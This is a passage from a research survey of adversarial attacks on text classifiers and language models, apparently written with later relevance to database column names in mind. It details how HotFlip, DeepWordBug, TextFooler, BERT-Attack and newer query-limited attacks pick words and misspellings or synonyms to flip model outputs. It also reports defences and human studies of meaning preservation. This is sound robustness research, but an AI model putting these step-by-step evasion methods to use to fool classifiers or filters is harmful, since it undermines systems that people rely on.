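estimated rise = Σ [g_ik(new character) − g_ik(old character)], for k = j to n.

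A long chain of flips would look more harmful than a single flip because it has more terms. HotFlip therefore divides the sum by √(2N), where N is the number of flips. This is the length of a vector with N entries of −1 and N of +1.

One edit is often not enough, so HotFlip runs a beam search that keeps b altered texts in each of up to r rounds and recalculates the gradient for each text. It scores a sequence of edits by adding up the estimates for the individual edits. The search needs about b × r forward and backward passes. Measuring every candidate exactly would multiply that number by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

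Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-based classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. They changed at most 10% of a story's characters, and no edit could turn a word into another word in the vocabulary. The attack succeeded on more than 90% of stories, counting only errors that the classifier made with at least 90% confidence. When they required only 50% confidence, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. In one story about the Soweto township, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label from World to Science/Technology. The edits had little effect on crowdworkers, whose median accuracy was 87.49% on the original stories and 85.71% on the altered ones.

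To see why such small changes had such large effects, they looked up which words the classifier represented most similarly to the misspelled ones. The nearest to "pas!t" were "pasturing", "pasture" and "pastor", and the nearest to "actr" included "act" and "actress". The original word was not among the first five in either case. A character-based model produces a vector for any string, and the vector for a misspelling can be close to that of a different word.

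Because HotFlip is fast, Ebrahimi and colleagues could generate new adversarial examples throughout training. Training on these examples cut the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3% and lowered the error on ordinary stories from 8.27% to 7.65%. Training on random letter changes left the success rate at 95.6%. They attribute the still-high rate of 69.3% mainly to the test attack's beam search, which was too slow to use in training.

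They also applied the method to whole words, but to preserve the meaning they required the original word and its replacement to have similar vectors and the same part of speech. Under these rules, one or two replacements could change the classifier's label for only 41 film reviews, 2% of those it had got right.

### DeepWordBug: finding the word without gradients

A black-box attacker has no access to the model's gradients. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepWordBug, an attack for this setting. It first finds the words the classifier depends on, then misspells them without choosing the misspellings carefully.

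It has several ways to score a word. If F is the classifier's score for its current answer and x₁ … xₙ are the words, the scores for word i are:

- Replace-1: F(x₁ … xᵢ … xₙ) − F(x₁ … unknown … xₙ)
- Temporal head: F(x₁ … xᵢ) − F(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)
- Temporal tail: F(xᵢ … xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ)

In "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the head score for "favorite" compares the model's outputs on "This is definitely my favorite" and "This is definitely my". The tail score compares its outputs on "favorite restaurant" and "restaurant". A fourth score adds the head score to a weighted tail score. The attack then edits words in order of rank, swapping two letters or substituting, deleting or inserting one in each word, until it has used up its edit budget. The number of queries grows only linearly with the length of the text.

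The choice of edit hardly matters against a model with a fixed vocabulary, because the model treats almost every typo as the same "unknown" word. There are about 8 billion strings of seven letters and perhaps 50,000 words in a model's dictionary, so a random typo almost never produces another word. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the four edits did similar damage for the same number of altered words. Enlarging the dictionary from 5,000 to 20,000 words also made little difference.

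They tested two classifiers on eight datasets of news, reviews, questions and email. With a budget of 30, the tail score cut the word-based classifier's accuracy by an average of 68% of its original value, and Replace-1 cut the character-based one's by 48%. On news stories, the word-based classifier's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 21.3%. Misspelling randomly chosen words lowered its accuracy by only about 7% on average over the eight datasets, so most of the attack's effect comes from ranking the words. Examples made against one word-based model also lowered the accuracy of others from around 90% to between 20% and 50%.

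The limit of 30 edits is generous, however. The average news story had 41 words, so 30 edits could misspell about three-quarters of them. In one printed example, an email about a gas pipeline begins "sujbect woulg yuo hvae an". A person could work that out, but would certainly notice the errors. HotFlip changed about 4% of characters on average, which is a much fairer test of whether a model can handle occasional typos.

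About 70% of the unknown words in the spam dataset came from spam, so misspelling words pushes an email towards the spam label. The attack therefore worked better at getting legitimate mail blocked than at getting spam through, though a spammer needs the latter.

### Does a spelling checker undo the edits?

A common objection to character attacks is that if a reader can repair the word, a program should be able to as well. Alsmadi (2021) raises it in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Text Analysis and Generation*, describing character attacks as simple and easy to defend against with spell checking.

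Gao and colleagues put an automatic corrector in front of their news classifier. When the attack inserted one letter per word, the corrector raised accuracy from 12.3% to 82.1%, close to the 88.5% the classifier reached without an attack. When the attack deleted two letters per word, accuracy rose only from 14.3% to 33.7%. Belinkov and Bisk ran naturally misspelled text through Google's spelling checker before Google Translate. The BLEU score for German rose from 18.6 to 25.0, compared with 38.7 for clean text. For Czech it fell from 12.3 to 11.2, perhaps because the checker often offered a long list of word forms and Belinkov and Bisk always took the first.

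Pruthi and colleagues built a stronger corrector for this purpose. Their recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and the number of times each letter appears in between, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" have the same representation. It uses the surrounding sentence to predict the intended word. When it can't identify the word, it can pass the string on unchanged, use a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or substitute a neutral word such as "a". The table gives BERT's accuracy on film reviews.

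| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Training on random typos | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary spelling checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, larger second recogniser | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

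Adversarial training was nearly useless, because the model did not generalise to misspellings of new words. The recogniser recovered most of the lost accuracy. Passing unrecognised words to a second recogniser left 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.6% when they were replaced with the neutral word "a", yet the neutral word protected BERT better under attack. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, the share of different misspellings that lead to different outputs. Replacing every unrecognised string with "a" leaves the attacker fewer distinct inputs to try. However, the recogniser also overwrites correct words it doesn't know. On a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, it replaced some names of people and places and lowered accuracy without any attack from 89% to 84%.

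All of these figures depend on Pruthi and colleagues' rules, which let the attacker edit only the inside of words of four letters or more. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues removed such rules one at a time. Their attack, Charmer, finds the positions that matter most, tries every character there, keeps the most harmful edit and repeats, up to ten times for film reviews. They ran it against Pruthi's recogniser and against *Robust Encodings* (2020), which groups easily confused words and gives each group one code. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

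| What the attacker may do | Recogniser | Robust Encodings |
|---|---|---|
| Obey all five rules | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| Also edit short words | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| Also edit a word twice | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Also edit last letters | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Also edit first letters | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Also use characters other than lowercase English letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Ignore all five rules | 100% | 100% |

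Without the rules, the attack needed an average of 1.28 edits to beat the recogniser. Neither defence allows for an added space, which splits a word in two. Abad Rocamora and colleagues concede that such an edit may destroy a word, but argue that the sentence as a whole keeps its meaning. They support this with the similarity of sentence vectors, which is a weaker check than asking readers.

So the objection holds for ordinary typos in ordinary words, but not against an attacker who knows which edits the checker expects. It also assumes there is a correct spelling to restore, which is doubtful for a column name that the database's owner has shortened or changed on purpose.

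### Typing errors and current language models

Large language models have seen many typos in training. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites a translation test in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, handled misspellings almost as well as people and far better than the systems of 2017. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked at the tokenizer alone. They gave models correctly spelled words cut into the wrong pieces and found that the models still understood them, treating them as if they were misspelled. Stronger models coped better, and results worsened as the pieces moved further from the usual ones.

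Typos do more damage on reasoning problems. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put one typo into each of 10% of the words in four benchmarks covering reading, common sense and school mathematics. The typos were random, not chosen to do the most damage. Average accuracy for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model released earlier in 2026 and since superseded, fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with wrong keys and to 85.8% with swapped letters. With its reasoning mode on, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8% with wrong keys and to 81.8% with swapped letters. Inserting "um" or "you know" barely affected the smaller open models, so longer text was not the cause. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the fragments that misspelled words break into, which take up a disproportionate share of the model's attention.

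Part of the loss, though, comes from swaps that change the problem itself. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 84.5% to 56.9% with swapped characters. When the swaps hit digits, 77% of answers that had been correct became wrong, compared with 33% otherwise. Changing 48 to 84 gives the problem a different right answer, and no reader could recover the original, so the changed problem is not an adversarial example by the usual definition. The 33% is the fairer measure of the effect of misspelling, and it is still large.

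In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) left numbers unchanged for this reason. They tested 18 open models in 12 languages, using a typo generator based on keyboard layouts and the way people's hands move. English-speaking judges found an average of 10 of 15 of its sentences natural, compared with 4.8 for random typos. With typos in 10% of words, Qwen models' scores fell from just over 50 to about 45 on multiple-choice reading questions and hardly changed on textual entailment. The models handled the natural-looking typos better than random ones, possibly because their training data contained similar typos.

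It is unclear whether larger models are more robust. Zhu and colleagues found less damage at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, but *LANTERN* (2026), which used small open models, reports no clear link between size and robustness. The amount of noise also matters. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) treats its heaviest setting as a stress test rather than everyday typing, because that much noise may remove information that nobody could restore.

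Correcting typos before a model answers is still difficult. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a spelling checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to wrong-key typos on yes/no reading questions, but it made the loss from swapped letters worse because it often turned the misspelled word into the wrong real word. Asking the model to correct the text itself lowered accuracy on the same questions from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the answer depended on. Each trial used only 100 problems, but the same risk applies to any system that corrects its input before answering, including one that corrects a misspelled question before querying a database.

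Deliberately chosen typos can do far more damage than random ones. Against Llama 2, an open model from 2023, Charmer reversed 95% of correct judgements on film reviews by changing between two and three characters on average.

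## 2018 to 2020: searching for word substitutions

A spelling checker has nothing to correct when an attacker swaps one correctly spelled word for another. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) left DeepWordBug out of the comparisons in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* because they expected a spell check to remove its edits. But swapping words gives the attacker more to decide: which word to replace, what to replace it with, what limits to respect, and in what order to work through the text. HotFlip's whole-word version had changed the model's classification of only 2% of film reviews with one or two replacements. Later attacks allowed more replacements and searched for them much more thoroughly.

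### A genetic algorithm and a ranked list of synonyms

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm. Its basic step, called Perturb, picks a word at random, favouring words that have many close neighbours in a space of word vectors. It takes the eight nearest neighbours, drops any too far away, and uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the surrounding words. It then inserts whichever of these most raises the victim model's probability for the wrong label the attacker wants.

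Alzantot and colleagues used counter-fitted vectors so that a word's nearest neighbours would be synonyms. Counter-fitting, which Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues published in 2016, adjusts existing word vectors to bring known synonyms closer together and move known antonyms further apart.

The algorithm starts with 60 versions of the text, each with one Perturb replacement. If none of them gets the target label, it creates a new generation, keeping the best version unchanged. For each of the other 59 places, it picks two parents, with better versions more likely to be picked, and builds a child that takes each word from one parent or the other at random. Perturb then changes one more word in the child. The search stops after 20 generations.

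The attack succeeded on 97% of IMDB film reviews against a recurrent neural network with 90% accuracy, changing 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version, which repeated Perturb without a population, succeeded on 52% and changed 19%. Both versions choose from the same candidate words, so the gain comes from the search. In one negative review, the attack changed "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "horrific acting, horrific plot" and "kids" to "youngsters", and the model then classified the review as positive. The attack could edit only the second sentence of each pair in SNLI, where it succeeded on 70% of items and changed 23% of the words. These sentences average nine words, and greedy Perturb never succeeded on them within the limit on changed words.

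Ren and colleagues took their synonyms from WordNet and put the effort into the order of replacement. For each word wᵢ, their program tries every synonym and keeps the one that lowers the probability of the correct label the most. Call that drop ΔPᵢ. The program also measures the word's saliency Sᵢ, which works like DeepWordBug's Replace-1 score. The two numbers combine into a score:

Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ · ΔPᵢ

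Softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. The program then replaces words from the highest score down until the label changes.

On IMDB reviews, this attack lowered a convolutional network's accuracy from 86.6% to 5.5% by replacing 3.8% of the words. Ordering the same synonyms by saliency alone lowered accuracy nearly as much, to 9.6%, but replaced 14.4% of the words. The order therefore mattered mainly for how much of the text had to change. Tasks with more than two labels were harder to attack. On news topics, the same kind of network's accuracy fell only from 90.6% to 56.7%, though the attack replaced 16.8% of the words.

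WordNet has no useful synonyms for names and numbers, so the program may also replace one with a frequent name or number of the same type from texts with other labels. This can change what a text states. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the only edit to a hostile review puts a 7 into the reviewer's mark of "1/10". The rest of the review still makes the reviewer's opinion clear, but the edit changes the meaning of the mark.

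### TextFooler, step by step

In TextFooler, Jin and colleagues dropped the population of texts and returned to greedy search, with a larger pool of candidates and more checks. The attack needs the victim model's score for each label but not its gradients.

It begins by ranking the words. Let F_Y(X) be the victim's score for the correct label Y on text X. The program deletes each word in turn and records the effect:

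Iᵢ = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without wᵢ)

If the deletion alone changes the label to some other label Z, the word gets extra credit for the rise in Z's score:

Iᵢ = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without wᵢ)] + [F_Z(X without wᵢ) − F_Z(X)]

The program then removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to wreck the grammar.

For the highest-ranked word, it collects up to 50 candidates from the counter-fitted vectors. A candidate's vector must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word's vector, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. It then uses a part-of-speech tagger to remove candidates of a different word class.

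The program next checks the whole sentence. It puts each remaining candidate into the text, converts the result into a vector with Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, and discards the candidate if the cosine similarity falls below a threshold ε. Jin and colleagues describe this as a comparison with the original text, but their pseudocode compares the new text with the text as altered so far, which would let small shifts add up.

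Finally, the program runs the victim model on every surviving candidate. If any of them changes the label, it picks the one whose sentence is most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the correct label's score, if any does, and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

As with DeepWordBug, much of the attack's effect comes from ranking the words. When Jin and colleagues picked words to replace at random, keeping the share of changed words the same, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. Removing the sentence check lowered accuracy further, to 6.2%, but made the replacements worse. In "their computer animated faces are very expressive", the full attack replaced "expressive" with "affective", while the version without the check used "diction".

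### One short review, with invented numbers

The candidates and scores in this example are made up. The victim model scores the review "A charming film with a clever script" as 0.94 positive and 0.06 negative.

Deleting "charming" lowers the positive score to 0.61, so its importance is 0.33. Deleting "clever" lowers the score to 0.70, so its importance is 0.24. "Script" and "film" have importances of 0.04 and 0.01, and "a" and "with" are stop words. (If deleting "charming" had lowered the positive score to 0.40, the label would have changed, and the importance would have been 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08.) TextFooler therefore starts with "charming", then moves to "clever". Suppose ε is 0.80.

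| Word | Candidate | Word class | Sentence similarity | Positive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charming | delightful | adjective | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| charming | cute | adjective | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| charming | seductive | adjective | 0.74 | not tested |
| charming | charm | noun | not computed | not tested |
| clever | smart | adjective | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| clever | crafty | adjective | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| clever | cunning | adjective | 0.84 | 0.35 |

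"Charm" fails the word-class check and "seductive" fails the sentence check. Neither of the two remaining candidates brings the positive score below 0.5, so the program keeps "cute", which lowers it more. Both "crafty" and "cunning" then change the label. "Cunning" lowers the score further, but the program picks "crafty" because it stays closer to the original. The model labels the result, "A cute film with a crafty script", as negative, though most readers would still take it as mild praise.

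The attack changed two words out of seven and used 13 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and five for the candidates. Real attacks need more queries because the candidate lists are longer. Against BERT, TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries for reviews of about 20 words.

The example also shows a weakness of greedy search. Replacing "clever" with "cunning" might have been enough by itself, but TextFooler would never test this because it had already chosen "cute" and does not revisit earlier choices.

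### BERT-Attack: candidates from the surrounding sentence

TextFooler looks up candidate substitutes for a word in the same list regardless of context. In an example from Jin and colleagues, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Testify" is close to one sense of "show", but not the one used here.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used the original BERT model to propose replacement words, then tested them against a copy of BERT fine-tuned on a task such as classifying reviews. BERT is a masked language model, trained to predict hidden words in a text from the words on either side.

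It ranks words much as TextFooler does, but masks each word instead of deleting it. It considers only a fixed share of the highest-ranked words to limit the number of edits.

To find replacements, the program feeds the whole text into the original BERT once, without hiding any words, and takes the K most probable words at every position. Li and colleagues explain why the words stay visible with the example "I like the cat". If the program hid "cat", BERT could predict "dog" just as readily, since both make an equally fluent sentence. With "cat" visible, the predictions stay closer to its meaning. Leaving the words visible also saves time, because one pass supplies candidates for the entire text.

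BERT's tokenizer splits rare words into pieces, and the program gets K predictions for each piece. A word in three pieces with ten predictions each has 1,000 possible combinations. The program converts these back into words, uses BERT to score how plausible each one is, and keeps the best K. If the attack skipped such words instead, BERT's accuracy under attack on one entailment test would be 14.7% rather than 11.9%.

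The program filters out stop words. For sentiment tasks, it also filters out antonyms, because "good" and "bad" fit the same places in a sentence and BERT does not distinguish them. It then tries the candidates on the victim model and stops as soon as one changes the label. If none does, it keeps the most harmful one and moves to the next word. It uses no part-of-speech tagger or sentence encoder during the search. Li and colleagues used a sentence encoder only to measure the results and to filter out those whose meaning had changed too much.

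In a favourable IMDB review, the attack changed "I highly recommend it" to "I inordinately recommend it", and the model then labelled the review negative. In a pair from MNLI, an entailment dataset with more varied sources than SNLI, it changed "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies". The second sentence of the pair says that all the rooms have balconies, and the model's answer changed from contradiction to neutral. "Many" fits the sentence as well as "some" but is not a synonym. Li and colleagues concede that their candidates are sometimes antonyms or unrelated words.

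### What the algorithms know about language

All four attacks use the victim model to find which words affect its output. Their information about the language itself comes from a few sources.

| Attack | Source of candidates | Other linguistic information |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | Counter-fitted word vectors | Language model that scores a word among its neighbours; list of articles and prepositions to leave alone |
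| Ren and colleagues | WordNet synonyms | Types of names and numbers, and how often each occurs under each label |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted word vectors | Part-of-speech tags; sentence vectors; list of stop words |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions from the whole sentence | BERT's plausibility ratings for words in pieces; list of stop words; list of antonyms, for sentiment only |

The counter-fitted vectors and WordNet relate single words without using the sentence around them. BERT's predictions, the language model and the sentence vectors all need a sentence, which a column name lacks.

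None of these sources of substitute words takes the task into account, so a substitution can change the right answer. Jin and colleagues give the example of the premise "a kid with red hat is running", which entails the hypothesis "a kid is running". If the attack changes the hypothesis to "a girl is running", the right answer becomes neutral, because the kid may be a boy.

### Results on BERT

The next table compares the two later attacks on BERT models that Li and colleagues and Jin and colleagues fine-tuned for each task. It uses Li and colleagues' figures, from 1,000 test items per dataset. Accuracy and the share of changed words are percentages, and queries are averages per item. For entailment, the attack edits either the first sentence (the premise) or the second (the hypothesis).

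| Data | Words | Accuracy before | TextFooler: accuracy | Words changed | Queries | BERT-Attack: accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 4,403 | 15.5 | 1.1 | 1,558 |
| Yelp reviews | 157 | 95.6 | 6.6 | 12.8 | 743 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 273 |
| IMDB reviews | 215 | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 1,134 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 454 |
| News topics | 43 | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 357 | 10.6 | 15.4 | 213 |
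| SNLI, hypothesis | 8 | 89.4 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 60 | 7.4 | 12.4 | 16 |
| SNLI, premise | 18 | 89.4 | 20.8 | 33.4 | 142 | 16.1 | 9.3 | 30 |
| MNLI, hypothesis | 11 | 85.1 | 9.6 | 15.2 | 78 | 7.9 | 8.8 | 19 |
| MNLI, premise | 21 | 85.1 | 25.3 | 26.5 | 152 | 11.9 | 7.9 | 44 |

(Jin and colleagues' own figures for Yelp are slightly different: 97.0% before the attack, 13.9% of words changed and 827 queries.)

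Both attacks left BERT with well under a quarter of its accuracy on most of the tests. They differed more in how many words they changed. On a fake-news article of 885 words, BERT-Attack changed about ten words and TextFooler about a hundred. TextFooler did better only on the SNLI hypotheses. Li and colleagues expected their method to struggle there because an eight-word sentence gives BERT little context to predict from, and they suggest combining it with ordinary synonym lists for short texts. A database schema gives BERT even less context.

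The genetic attack needed far more queries and time. It reduced BERT's accuracy to 45.7% on IMDB with 6,493 queries per review, and to 58.3% on fake news with 28,508 queries per article, though Li and colleagues could run it on only 50 texts from each dataset. On IMDB it took 2,582 seconds per review, compared with 42.4 for TextFooler and 16.0 for BERT-Attack.

TextFooler also beat the genetic attack on the older model that Alzantot and colleagues had attacked. It succeeded on 99.7% of IMDB reviews and changed 5.1% of the words, while the genetic attack succeeded on 97.0% and changed 14.7%. This does not show that TextFooler's greedy search is better, because the two attacks had different limits. TextFooler chooses from up to 50 neighbours per word. The genetic attack chooses from at most eight, as does the version by Morris and colleagues, and may change no more than 20% of the words in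 a review. When Alzantot and colleagues gave both kinds of search the same candidates, the genetic one did much better.

Some of the "errors" are due to the altered text rather than the model. In Li and colleagues' tests, human judges' accuracy also fell, from 90% to 70% on altered MNLI pairs but only from 91% to 85% on altered IMDB reviews.

### How far the examples depend on one model

Jin and colleagues' examples transferred only moderately to other models. On IMDB, the two older networks still correctly classified 84.1% and 85.1% of the reviews altered to fool BERT. On SNLI the corresponding figures were 58.2% and 54.6%, so entailment examples transferred better. Li and colleagues found the same pattern.

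In *FireBERT*, Mein, Hartman and Morris (2020) fine-tuned a new copy of BERT on the original data, without adversarial examples, and tested it on examples that TextFooler had made against an earlier copy. The earlier copy scored 0.2% on the altered IMDB reviews and 2.9% on the altered MNLI pairs, while the new copy scored 82.7% and 50.1%. Most of the altered reviews and many of the altered pairs had therefore fooled the earlier copy only because of accidents in its training run. In one pair, TextFooler had changed "extra" to "additive" in the sentence "I need a way to add something extra". Among the words near "extra", "additive" was one of only two that led the model to the wrong answer.

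Examples collected in advance are a weak test of a defence. Mein and colleagues trained BERT on automatically generated substitutions and raised its accuracy on the stored MNLI examples to 80.0%. When TextFooler attacked the retrained model directly, accuracy fell to 31.6%, compared with 12.7% for the undefended model. Their best combination of defences reached 54.5% under direct attack, but lowered accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs from 85.1% to 74.3%.

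Other attempts at adversarial training also had modest results. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews to the training data and gained no robustness, although the model classified nearly all the altered training reviews correctly. Jin and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on short reviews, and Li and colleagues from 7.9% to 23.1% on MNLI.

### Word substitution on newer models

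The BERT models in these experiments had about 110 million parameters and did one task each. Commercial language models are much larger, do many tasks and often return only an answer, without the probabilities that TextFooler needs. Recent attacks are therefore mostly designed to work with few queries on models that return only a label.

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) first replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes, then uses the remaining queries to make the text more like the original. Earlier attacks of this kind settle one position at a time and never return to it, as TextFooler did with "cute". LBA can revise any position it has changed. It repeatedly picks one at random, tries another synonym there, and tends to keep the result if it reads well, resembles the original and changes a position that was often changed in successful examples.

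With at most 50 queries per short film review, LBA succeeded on 89.6% of reviews against Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (changing 14.9% of the words), 96.6% against Vicuna, an open model of the same size (11.4%), and 71.7% against a small GPT-4o model (19.8%). On the longer Yelp reviews, with 200 queries, it succeeded on 63.1%, 74.7% and 50.7%, respectively. The rival methods in the comparison would have the same success rates, since all of them start with the same random replacements, but LBA changes fewer words. Volunteers who read short reviews that LBA had altered to fool BERT gave the original label to only 70.4%, so some of these successes probably reflect reviews whose sentiment had really changed. All three target models were also old by late 2026.

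*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a small set of words whose presence keeps the model's label almost constant, whatever happens to the other words. In the review fragment "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the set is "great" and "character". The attack then replaces those words, still using candidates from the counter-fitted vectors of 2016. Liang and colleagues found that language models answering without task-specific training were highly vulnerable and that fine-tuned ones were more robust, though they attacked only small models, such as a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

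Researchers still use genetic search. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports an attack that lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on news topics from 91.6% to 56.9% with about 204 queries per story. One of its edits replaced "Congress" with "Senate", which keeps the story's topic but names a different body.

Whether synonyms do more harm than typos seems to depend on how good the synonyms are. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested models that judge which of two long answers people would prefer. TextFooler changed 15.6% of the judgements of ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, while DeepWordBug's misspellings changed 25%. Misspellings also affected GPT-4o more than synonyms did. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found the reverse when a language model graded students' answers. Synonyms lowered its reliability more than typos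 or any other kind of edit tested. However, the synonyms came from a general-purpose library for altering text, and some changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so the grader may have been right to mark those answers wrong.

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to rewrite three benchmarks with synonyms, without searching for substitutions that cause errors, and ran 23 language models on the results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by an average of 7.7 points. GPT-5-mini fell 9.3 points from 80.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell 8.8 from 84.9%. Rearranging the sentences without changing the words lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on average. On SQuAD, where the rewriting left the answers unchanged, synonyms lowered F1 by 3.4 points and rearrangement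 by 2.7.

The MMLU figure probably overstates the models' weakness. Kostić and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to preserve technical terms, but in one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, it changed the correct choice, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong one, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". The original phrases are names of theories, and a student who knew the subject might also hesitate over the new versions. A column name can also be a fixed term.

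Larger models lost more points on MMLU than small ones, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. This must be partly because the smallest models' scores had little room to fall. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing among four choices would give, and lost 0.9 points. On SQuAD, where even most of the small models did reasonably well on the original questions, larger models tended to lose less.

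## 2020 to 2021: do the substituted words keep the meaning?

An attack program counts a success whenever the victim model's answer changes. But if the edit changed what the text means, the new answer may be right, in which case counting it as a success overstates the model's weakness. In a review that called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", and BERT's label changed from negative to positive, as many readers' judgments would have.

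Ebrahimi and colleagues warned in 2017 that replacing a word is much more likely to change the meaning of a text than replacing a letter. Later word-level attacks tried to prevent this by using word vectors, sentence vectors and part-of-speech tags. In 2020, Morris and colleagues asked people to judge whether those safeguards worked.

### What readers thought of the published attacks

Morris and colleagues used TextFooler against BERT and the genetic attack against a recurrent neural network, on film and business reviews. For each attack on each dataset, they took 100 successful examples and showed each one, beside its original, to ten crowdworkers. The workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", and the meaning counted as preserved if the average was at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic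 attack 2.70. In one failed example, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

Alzantot and colleagues ran a human study of the genetic attack and reported that its texts were similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues argue that the word "similar" inflates such ratings, because people tend to call two passages similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. In Morris and colleagues' own study, though, only about five of the ten judges on average chose the most common answer.

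They also ran a grammar checker, which found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Judges who saw a shuffled mix of real and altered short reviews told them apart 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) independently found similar problems. Most attacks fooled the classifiers, but the altered text was often unnatural and often no longer fit its original label.

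### Tightening the thresholds

Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that matched human judgement. Workers rated pairs of words at different levels of vector similarity, and the researchers used the ratings to raise the minimum similarity for a substitution from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9. Jin and colleagues' own description gives TextFooler's minimum as 0.7. Using the 0.9 threshold, Morris and colleagues generated examples at five levels of sentence similarity between 0.95 and 0.99. Judges agreed on average that the meaning was preserved at 0.98. The researchers then added the grammar checker, kept TextFooler's search, and ran the attack on BERT again.

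| Data | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, strict limits | Success rate, original limits | Success rate, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

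The word threshold caused most of the drop in attack success. When Morris and colleagues removed only that threshold, the success rate on short film reviews went back up to 52.9%. The rate was 28.7% when they removed only the sentence threshold and 11.6% when they removed only the grammar checker.

Holding the limits equal also allowed a fair comparison of the two searches. On short film reviews, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's greedy search (95.0% against 91.1% under the original limits, and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones), but it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

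The strict attack still finds real errors. In a review that tells people to buy the soundtrack instead, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" turned BERT's label from negative to positive, though any reader would still call the review negative. However, Chiang and Lee (2022) found in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* that many of the surviving edits put a verb in the wrong form, which the grammar checker tends to miss. When they deliberately introduced an average of 4.37 verb errors per news story, the checker reported 0.97 errors.

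### Judging one substitution at a time

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) argued against these attacks more forcefully in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. Using 1,000 news stories and 1,000 Yelp reviews, they ran four attacks on BERT: TextFooler, Ren and colleagues' WordNet attack, BERT-Attack, and BAE, which also takes its candidates from BERT but requires higher sentence similarity.

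The crowdworkers judged single substitutions because people comparing two long passages may not look closely at what changed. For each attack, they rated 100 word pairs shown alone and another 100 shown in an eleven-word excerpt with the changed word highlighted. The scale ran from 1 to 7, and 5 meant "somewhat agree" that the meaning was preserved.

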